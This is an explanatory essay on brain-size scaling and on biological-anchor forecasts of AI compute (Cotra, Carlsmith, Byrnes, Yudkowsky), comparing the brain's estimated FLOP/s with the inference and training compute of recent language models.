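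Even the larger figures depend on the assumption that a bigger body needs the bigger brain that comes with it. Some genes affect the growth of both brain and body, so the extra brain tissue may be partly a by-product of growing a bigger body. When researchers bred rodents for larger or smaller bodies, brain size changed too, with exponents between 0.2 and 0.4. Van Schaik and Triki's team treat the similarity to their own exponent of 0.27 as support for their method. The similarity fits the by-product explanation equally well, and if that explanation is right, the exponent doesn't measure how much brain tissue a body needs.

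### A line that turns out to be curved

Jerison's formula uses the same exponent for mammals of every size, which produces a straight line when brain mass is plotted against body mass on logarithmic scales. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this with data from 1,504 species and found a curve. Among heavier mammals, brain mass rises more slowly with body mass, and the relationship is about 44 percent weaker in the largest species than in the smallest.

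An earlier paper, *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers and colleagues, 2021), attributed the varying slopes to shifts in the relationship at major transitions in mammal evolution, which left different groups following different lines. Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each group. They also found a similar curve in 1,182 species of bird.

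The curve helps explain why large animals tend to have low EQs. A straight line predicts too large a brain for a very heavy mammal, so the 76 percent of an elephant's brain that Jerison's formula assigns to its body is probably too high.

The curve also weakens the biological case for the formula. Brain size would not be expected to curve this way if it followed surface area or energy use at a fixed exponent. The curve remained when Venditti and colleagues added measured metabolic rates for 572 species to their analysis, and when they accounted for how efficiently the brain's regions connect in a smaller set of 104 species. They don't know what causes it. A more recent paper, *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, accepts the curve and its implications for earlier work on relative brain size.

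### Senses and movement in the expected brain

Larger animals have more skin to feel with, more muscle to control, and larger hearts and guts. A regression of brain size on body mass can't separate the brain tissue that handles each. Researchers also disagree about what the portion of brain size that body mass predicts is for. Jerison explained it mainly by sensory signals, whereas *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* describes an assumption that it serves functions such as temperature control and cell metabolism.

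The excess reflects sensory and motor abilities as well as cognition. van Schaik and Song (2023) cite evidence that larger brains go with richer senses and more precise movement, such as the electrical sense of some fish and the skilled hands of some primates. An animal that evolved better eyesight without growing a larger body would have a higher EQ, even if it were no better at solving problems. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, found that primate cognition evolved closely together with sensory and motor functions, which makes their contributions to brain size hard to separate.

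Jerison later described the excess more cautiously, as processing capacity "beyond that attributable to differences among species in body size" (*Animal Intelligence as Encephalization*, 1985). In that phrase he describes a statistical association and makes no claim about what the rest of the brain is for.

The 14 percent figure for humans is therefore a share of brain mass based on an average across mammals, and it covers the senses and movement as well as bodily regulation.

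## How forecasters turn brain figures into AI compute requirements

Early forecasters expected AI to match people soon after affordable computers matched the brain. Later forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take, which is a longer calculation with more places for error. Forecasters can subtract a share of the brain for running the body in either case, such as the 14 percent from Jerison's formula, but the effect depends on how they use the brain figure.

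### Waiting for the hardware

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, according to *Moore's Law*, a summary of a later dispute about such forecasts. He extrapolated the growth of computers' processing power until it matched his estimate for the brain. By 1998 he estimated the brain's processing power at 1e14 instructions per second and expected cheap computers to reach that in the 2020s.

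In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2e16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that figure by about 2020 and AI to match human intelligence by 2029. In later books he also scaled up from models of small parts of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina. In one example that Carlsmith describes, a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used about 1e8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, a brain of 1e11 neurons would need 1e15. Kurzweil got a whole-brain figure of 1e14 from a model of how the brain locates sounds.

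In 2020, the V100 chip delivered 1e14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. By that measure, Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly close if one instruction counts as one FLOP. Kurzweil's was about 2,000 times too high, since $1,000 bought only about 1e13 FLOP/s at that price.

But a V100 didn't come with a program that could do what a brain does. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software could be an obstacle. Moravec argued that computer power was the "pacing factor" for AI, and Kurzweil gave software a chapter of his 2005 book. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which means running the system many times. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. According to *Bio Anchors*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong because he ignored training.

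### From the brain to a training budget

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She derived an amount of training compute from each of several biological quantities, which she called anchors. She then weighted these amounts and estimated when that much compute would be affordable.

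#### How large the model is

Cotra's work, which draws on Carlsmith's report, uses a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. She multiplies this estimate by ten, so her transformative model uses about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of work that would take a person one second, however fast the computer does it.

The factor of ten is a judgement about how AI designs compared with nature's in 2020. Part of the evidence came from comparing AI systems with animals whose brains seemed to use similar amounts of computation. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites Cotra's comparison of a honeybee with a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Alexander found it hard to see how the two could be equally impressive.

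The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra expects a transformative model running at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. People, for instance, read about four words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. These ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on roughly 30, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses.

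#### How much experience it needs

Cotra then calculates training compute with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the subjective time a model has to act before its performance can be measured for training. The last factor, K × P^α, is the number of horizons of training the model needs. In one worked example, Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many horizons.

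Cotra's example is a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes it must be larger than a bee's brain but can be smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Learning a game takes a few hours, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The result is about 2e25 FLOP, which she thought would cost $200 million in 2020. Her printed equation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but 3e9 gives her answer.

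With the same K and α, a transformative model of 3e14 parameters would take about 6e30 FLOP to train with a one-second horizon and about 2e38 FLOP with a one-year horizon. Cotra's medians for the neural network anchors span a similar range, from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra begins her argument for a long horizon with how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, trained for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players practise for a few. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra thinks evolution selected for that ability over many generations. It might then take months or years of subjective time during training to tell which of two similar models learns better.

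The horizon could also be much shorter. People can reward a model immediately for actions they expect to have benefits later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

#### A lifetime and the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes it as the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. That is about 1e9 seconds, so the brain figure gives

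1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Cotra's final value is higher. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that her median for this anchor is about 1e28 FLOP and that she gives the anchor a weight of only 5 percent. CeSIA says low values are doubtful because human technology is generally less efficient than nature.

The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) sets out Cotra's arithmetic. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. She assumes that 1e21 animals were alive at any given time and that the average one performed 1e4 FLOP/s, about as much as a nematode worm. The product of these three figures is 1e41 FLOP. Cotra gives this anchor a weight of 10 percent.

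Some accounts instead give 1e45 FLOP, a figure from a separate calculation by Ege Erdil. He estimated the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it into computation at Landauer's limit. Ahuja and Schmidt redid the conversion using the efficiency of real brains and bodies and got between 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP leaves out the environment in which the animals evolved. Sempere (2022) argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the total could therefore be too low by many orders of magnitude, because a computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate an environment. The size of the correction depends on how detailed that simulation has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt list proposals that range from less than 1e30 FLOP, which would be negligible compared with Cotra's total, to 1e60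 FLOP for simulating the Earth's molecules.

### Where running the body enters the forecast

Carlsmith's budget covers the whole brain, but the tasks he considers don't include running the body, so the budget is, if anything, too high. An overestimate doesn't weaken the claim that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough. It matters more for Cotra's forecast, because she uses the brain figure to predict how much computation a transformative model will need, and too high a figure makes her predicted date too late.

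However, her comparisons with animals may already correct for some of this. Suppose half of a bee brain's computation runs its body, and an AI system that uses as much computation as the whole bee brain recognises flowers as well as the bee does. The system is then half as efficient as the part of the bee's brain that recognises flowers. If the human brain also used half its computation to run the body, a forecaster could scale up from the bee to the whole human brain and get the right answer. Subtracting the body's share as well would count the same saving twice. The correction would be incomplete only if bees and people use different shares to run their bodies, and nobody has measured either share.

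In her account of the neural network anchors, Cotra adjusts the brain figure up by a factor of ten and subtracts nothing for running the body. A footnote makes a related point without giving a percentage. Mice can learn tricks even though evolution selected them for survival, not for learning tricks, so she would expect a model the size of a mouse's brain to learn substantially better than a mouse but be worse at other things a mouse needs to do to survive.

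Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the brain spends computation on plenty of things that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wouldn't need, and guesses that leaving them out would save "a factor of 2 or something". He gives no calculation for this guess. His example is the sense of smell, which is sensorimotor processing rather than bodily regulation, so the guess covers more than the circuits for heartbeat and hormones.

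### What the deduction is worth

If a compute requirement is proportional to the brain figure, removing half of the brain's computation halves the requirement, a reduction of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The lifetime anchor works this way because it multiplies the brain figure by a number of seconds.

Under the neural network anchors, the compute requirement falls faster than the brain figure. Cotra ties a model's parameter count to its FLOP per subjective second, so halving one halves the other, and a model with fewer parameters needs less experience to train. With the scaling exponent α at 0.8, training compute varies as the brain figure to the power 1.8, so halving the brain figure cuts the requirement by a factor of about 3.5, or 0.54 orders of magnitude.

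These reductions can be converted into time using the growth rate of effective compute, which combines the computation available for training with algorithmic efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Alexander, reports growth of 10.7 times a year, based on data from Epoch AI. The table shows how much sooner developers would reach the requirement if that rate continued.

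| Share of the brain's computation removed | Left from 1e15 FLOP/s | Fall in the lifetime anchor | Time saved | Fall in the neural network anchors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9e14 | 0.004 orders of magnitude | 1.5 days | 0.008 orders of magnitude | 3 days |
| 10% | 9e14 | 0.05 | 16 days | 0.08 | 1 month |
| 50% | 5e14 | 0.3 | 3.5 months | 0.54 | 6 months |
| 90% | 1e14 | 1 | 12 months | 1.8 | 21 months |

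Removing Jerison's 14 percent would save about three weeks on the lifetime anchor and six weeks on the neural network anchors. If effective compute grew only 3.6 times a year, the rate the retrospective attributes to Cotra's forecast, removing half would save about six and a half months on the lifetime anchor and a year on the neural network anchors.

The uncertainty in the brain figure is much larger. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, which corresponds to almost four years on the lifetime anchor and seven on the neural network anchors at the faster rate. The choice of horizon changes the neural network anchors by another seven orders of magnitude.

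A deduction for the human body has no effect on the evolution anchor, because the anchor is calculated from nematodes. Even seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each would perform less computation than the 1e25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigns to all animals, and for most of evolution there were no people. Nematodes have bodies to run too, but removing half of their computation would only lower the anchor from 1e41 to 5e40 FLOP, and evolution couldn't have produced animals without that half.

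### The argument for a much smaller brain figure

Byrnes thinks the whole-brain estimate is too high, for reasons that matter far more than the share spent on running the body. In 2023 he argued that 1e14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit for running an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once researchers have had a few years to make the algorithm efficient. He gave a 75 percent chance that a single gaming computer of the time would be enough. Its graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8e13 FLOP/s.

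He starts with Carlsmith's multiplication but uses lower inputs. He uses 1e14 synapses rather than 1e15, because the higher figure seems to come from treating every neuron like the large, richly connected cells of the cortex, and he chooses firing rates near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. These inputs give 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second. He allows 1 FLOP for each, while Carlsmith allowed up to 100.

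Byrnes then argues that an AI wouldn't have to imitate neurons, any more than a computer has to simulate a pocket calculator's transistors to multiply two numbers. He expects that writing the brain's learning algorithm directly for a computer chip would greatly reduce the compute required, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for this. This reduction is in addition to the factor of two for unneeded processing. He also suspects that the entire cerebellum mostly compensates for how slowly signals travel through neurons, a problem that chips don't have.

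If his inputs are right, the 100-fold saving would lower the requirement to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s. The saving is the weakest step because checking it would require knowing what algorithm the brain runs. Anyone who knew that would have little need to estimate the brain's computation from synapses.

Memory is another difficulty. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit in the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, roughly four times what the card holds, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. He also acknowledged that he had confused the information a system stores with the capacity it needs while learning. Byrnes kept his original probabilities, but the correction makes the case for a single gaming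 computer weaker than the case for 1e14 FLOP/s.

A critic of Byrnes's estimate pointed out that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply dense tables of numbers. Connections in the brain are sparse, so a dense table representing them would be mostly zeros. The critic assumed that the table would need 1e15 entries and that the card would process all of them 100 times a second, which comes to 1e17 FLOP/s. Replying to a different commenter, Byrnes argued that a program needn't copy the brain's neurons one by one. He and the critic could both be right, because the critic was estimating the compute needed to copy the brain's network, while Byrnes was estimating the compute needed for an algorithm that does the same job.

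Other forecasters have been closer to the critic. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after it was first demonstrated. Byrnes's limit is 3,000 times lower. Adjusting by a factor of two for parts of the brain that an AI doesn't need would close less than a tenth of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

### Whether the brain constrains AI at all

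Yudkowsky rejects this approach. In a dialogue published in December 2021, he argued that brains and AIs use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't imply that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. If he is right, subtracting the body's share from 1e15 FLOP/s would not make the figure useful for forecasting AI.

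Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but several countries could in 1920. No amount of extra engine power would have made up for the missing knowledge. Yudkowsky believes that human-level intelligence requires very little computation at minimum, and has said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually get AGI running on a home computer from 1995.

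The AlphaGo Zero example shows why Yudkowsky thinks the method of learning matters so much. A program can find good moves by playing millions of games, or a person can learn them from far fewer by thinking about why each one worked. *Bio Anchors* reports that he places the right anchor for training between evolution, which finds what works by trial and error, and childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from each experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. But evolution and childhood are 17 orders of magnitude apart, at 1e41 and 1e24 FLOP, so this anchor alone does little to narrow down when AGI will arrive.

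Cotra defends her method by arguing that the AI systems of 2020 had roughly the abilities it would predict. If transformative AI needed ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, those systems should have been far less capable than even a fruit fly. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, they should already have been as capable as primates or large birds. She thought neither was true, so she considered an error of several orders of magnitude fairly unlikely.

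Eleni Shor tested part of this defence by comparing bees with image-recognition models at learning a new category from a few examples, one of the hardest visual tasks bees can do. Bees and models performed about equally well and used roughly similar amounts of computation, but the bees needed orders of magnitude less prior practice at such tasks. Shor concluded that the results were broadly consistent with Cotra's claim that a transformative model would need about as much computation as a human brain.

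This is some evidence that brain figures help predict how much compute AI will need, but it covers one task at the scale of an insect brain. It also depends on the same conversion from synapses to FLOP as the human estimate. If each spike through a synapse took 100 FLOP instead of 1, the bee's brain would appear to use 100 times as much computation, and the models would look far more efficient than bees.

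The comparison doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection either. It is between brains and the AI methods of 2020, and he argued that researchers would find better methods. Cotra's forecast allows for gradual improvements in algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected changes that such a trend wouldn't capture.

### Why the forecast came out late

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on the 2050s. Alexander now considers that about twenty years too late, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data suggest that training efficiency triples each year, an increase of 200 percent.

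Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match one early network on that test fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress on transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that progress is faster on difficult tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. She had warned about this part of the forecast, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

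Her other growth assumptions held up better. She came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, though she left out the trend towards longer training runs. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

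The error in algorithmic progress is a factor of about 2.3 a year. One year of this error changes the compute available by more than excluding half of the brain would change the lifetime anchor. Over five years, the error compounds to a factor of about 65.

This diagnosis isn't final. AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he was judging Cotra's date against what forecasters expected in 2026, and their expectations could also be wrong. The growth rates are more certain, since they describe what has already happened. But even if the rates are right, the model can give the wrong date if the anchors are far from the compute AGI turns out to need.

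The choice of anchors seems to have mattered less than critics expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find new ones. Alexander finds that no new method of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by 2026, but he thinks existing methods are succeeding quickly.

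Forecasters still use brain figures as a convention. In 2025, Crox updated the growth rates in a model descended from Cotra's anchors. Sharma's 2026 figure of 1e16 FLOP/s per brain is the number Cotra got by multiplying 1e15 by ten, but Sharma uses it for the brain itself. Subtracting half of the per-brain figure for running the body would double Sharma's estimate of how many brains the world's computing capacity equals, a change well within that estimate's tenfold margin of error.

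## How much computation existing AI systems use

AI systems don't have to regulate a heartbeat or body temperature, so the computation they use indicates how much a cognitive task takes without a body to run. It is also easier to calculate than the brain's, because developers know every parameter and arithmetic step in their systems, and some publish enough for outsiders to work out the total.

### Two operations per parameter

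Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. For each token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter it uses therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, which gives a simple rule:

FLOP per token = 2 × number of parameters used

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains an example of the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token. One component of the company's larger model has three tables of h × d parameters each, for a total of 3hd, and performs 6hd FLOP per token.

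A model can store far more parameters than it uses at any one time. In a design called a mixture of experts, a layer contains many components called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts that uses 4 per token, and the 4 may differ from one token to the next. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a single token. Counting only these is similar to counting a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith does.

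Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active. The rule gives 2 × 5.2e10, or about 1e11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, the model would perform about 1e13 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and a hundredth of his central figure. *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (Exame, 2026) reports that the documentation for an October preview gave 49 billion active parameters, which would lower the result by 6 percent.

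| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6e10 | 2.6e12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8e10 | 9.8e12 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 1.0e11 | 1.0e13 |

The speed of 100 tokens a second is a convenient round number. It amounts to about 75 words a second, while people read about four. To generate text at reading speed, Mistral Large 4 would need about 5.5e11 FLOP/s, well below Carlsmith's range.

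### What the rule leaves out

The rule is approximate even for short texts. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which compares very small Greek and English models, warns that the number of active parameters doesn't measure FLOP or speed.

For long texts, the rule's biggest omission is attention, the process by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the attention computation for each new token and quadruples it for the whole text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of preceding text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27 percent as many FLOP per token as the company's previous model. The rule would wrongly predict that the newer model needs more, because it has more active parameters. The newer model saves computation by merging its records of neighbouring tokens into single entries and, in some layers, using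 only the entries that seem most relevant.

The rule also doesn't determine how many tokens a task takes. Many models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek's smaller model, Flash, gets results comparable to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it can write more of these steps. A small model that writes more tokens may therefore use as much computation as a large one.

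Comparing whole tasks avoids this problem. One of Carlsmith's examples is a software problem to solve within an hour. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 3.6e18 FLOP in an hour, enough for Mistral Large 4 to process about 35 million tokens. If the model solved the problem in 100,000 tokens, it would use about 1e16 FLOP, some 350 times less than the brain. But 100 copies running in parallel, each processing 350,000 tokens, would together use about as much as the brain.

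Memory can limit a model more than arithmetic does. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes, and the chip has to read 52 gigabytes of that for each token. A V100 could do the arithmetic for about 960 tokens a second. But even if its memory could hold the whole model, it could read enough for only 17 tokens a second, because it moves only about 900 gigabytes a second between its memory and processor. Companies get around this partly by serving many users at once, so that the chip can use each parameter it reads for several tokens.

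They also store parameters with fewer bits. DeepSeek uses 4 bits for each parameter in its experts, which allows 16 values, fewer than the 26 levels of strength that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse.

### How much of a person's work the models can do

A figure of 1e13 FLOP/s is useful evidence about human-level AI only if the models can do much of what people do. The models with published sizes are nearly as capable as the best available. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading closed models. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 61.7 percent on DeepSWE 1.1, a programming test, but Exame points out that this result doesn't establish a general lead.

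OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, so outsiders can't say how much computation those models used to get the results below. The 1e13 figure may not apply to them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take them about three hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

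An 80 percent success rate can be too low for long projects. If a project needs five tasks in a row, each with that success rate, and the failures are independent, all five will succeed only about a third of the time.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes METR's results as evidence against the version of Cotra's forecast with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon applies during training. A model could learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks.

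Mathematics tests cover only part of a mathematician's work. FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems maintained by Epoch AI, measures whether a model can solve problems that someone else has chosen, but mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

A score can also depend partly on the software around a model, which may control how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input.

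Easier tests can hide differences between models that appear on harder tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's smaller model matches the larger one on several tests of agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) but falls behind on more complex tasks.

One of Carlsmith's example tasks is an hour-long software problem, and Claude Mythos Preview can usually manage software tasks of that length. Another, reviewing a paper for *Nature*, depends more on judgement, which is harder to score than a problem with a definite answer. None of these tests involves surgery, calligraphy or any other work with the hands.

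### Why the brain might use more

If a model running at 1e13 FLOP/s does a desk job as well as a person, and Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain is right, the brain uses 100 times as much computation as the model. For bodily regulation alone to explain the difference, it would have to take 99 percent of the brain's computation. A forecaster who divided the computation by mass and assigned everything outside the cerebellum to bodily regulation would get only 90 percent.

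Other differences could explain more of the gap. The brain also processes touch and sound and controls hundreds of muscles, and the desk job may need none of this. The brain keeps learning as it works, whereas Mistral Large 4's parameters stay fixed after training. Carlsmith allowed as much computation for learning as for transmitting spikes. The brain may also have abilities that the model lacks and the job doesn't test.

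It's also possible that the brain and the model do the same work with different efficiency, as a person and a computer do when they multiply large numbers. Or there may be no gap, since 1e13 FLOP/s is within Carlsmith's range for the brain. The model's FLOP count is the same under every explanation, so it can't show which one is right.

If a model of known size does a piece of work well enough for the people who need it, the computation it used is enough for that work. On this evidence, some demanding programming and reasoning can be done with an amount of computation near or below the low end of the range estimated for the brain. This doesn't show that everything a programmer does could be done with that amount.

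### Training compute compared with a human lifetime

Training reverses the comparison, because AI systems can use far more computation to learn than a person does while growing up. Working backwards through the network to adjust its parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the token, so the usual estimate for training is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the total is

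6 × 4.9e10 × 3.3e13 = about 1e25 FLOP

This is ten times the 1e24 FLOP of the lifetime anchor, and it leaves out the later stages of training.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's list is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5e26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since then, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), and many developers don't publish their totals. Epoch AI extrapolated such trends and expected about 30 notable models to have been trained with more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

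These totals are estimates too. Where possible, Epoch AI calculates them from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For some models it infers the total from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. The uncertainty in the brain figure matters much more, as the table shows.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP by age 32 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training in lifetimes | Grok 4's training in lifetimes |
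|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 10 | 500 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 0.1 | 5 |

If half of the brain's computation were spent on running the body, excluding that half would double every figure in the last two columns. Grok 4 would then have used 1,000 lifetimes' worth of computation at the central estimate instead of 500.

#### More text than anyone could read

Much of the difference comes from how much text the models process. Someone who read four words a second for 16 hours a day from birth to age 32 would get through about 2.7 billion words. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be about 25 trillion words of English, more than 9,000 times as many.

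Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 4e11 FLOP per word, over 600 times less than the 2.5e14 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in the time it takes to read a word. The training total is high because the model is trained on so many words.

This may mean that AI learns less from each example. Shor's comparison with bees is some evidence for this, since the image-recognition models needed orders of magnitude more practice than the bees. But some of the additional text gives a model knowledge of many languages and professions that no single person has. A model that only had to match one programmer might need less text.

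People also learn from much more than text. Zheng and Meister estimated that the senses take in 1e9 bits per second, which adds up to about 1e18 bits by age 32. Even at 20 bits per token, DeepSeek's training text contains less than 1e15 bits, so by this measure the person has had over a thousand times as much data. Most of those bits may contribute little to reasoning, though, since people born blind miss most of them and still learn to talk and think.

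#### What the brain starts with

A newborn's brain also has a head start, because evolution has already shaped its layout, its learning rules and what the child finds rewarding. A language model usually starts training with random parameters. The 1e24 FLOP figure for a lifetime doesn't include the computation that went into evolution.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on this way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte, which is too little to specify the strengths of 1e14 synapses individually. It could still encode a good learning method, which might greatly reduce the amount of experience needed to learn.

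AI companies spend a lot of computation on experiments to find out which training methods work best, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. These experiments are similar to evolution's search, and a training total such as Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP doesn't include them, because it covers only the final model. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large training run.

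Better methods can also make up for a smaller training run. Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although it trained on more data than any model before it. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms. If they are right, Grok 4 could have reached the same abilities with less than the 500 lifetimes of computation that xAI used to train it.
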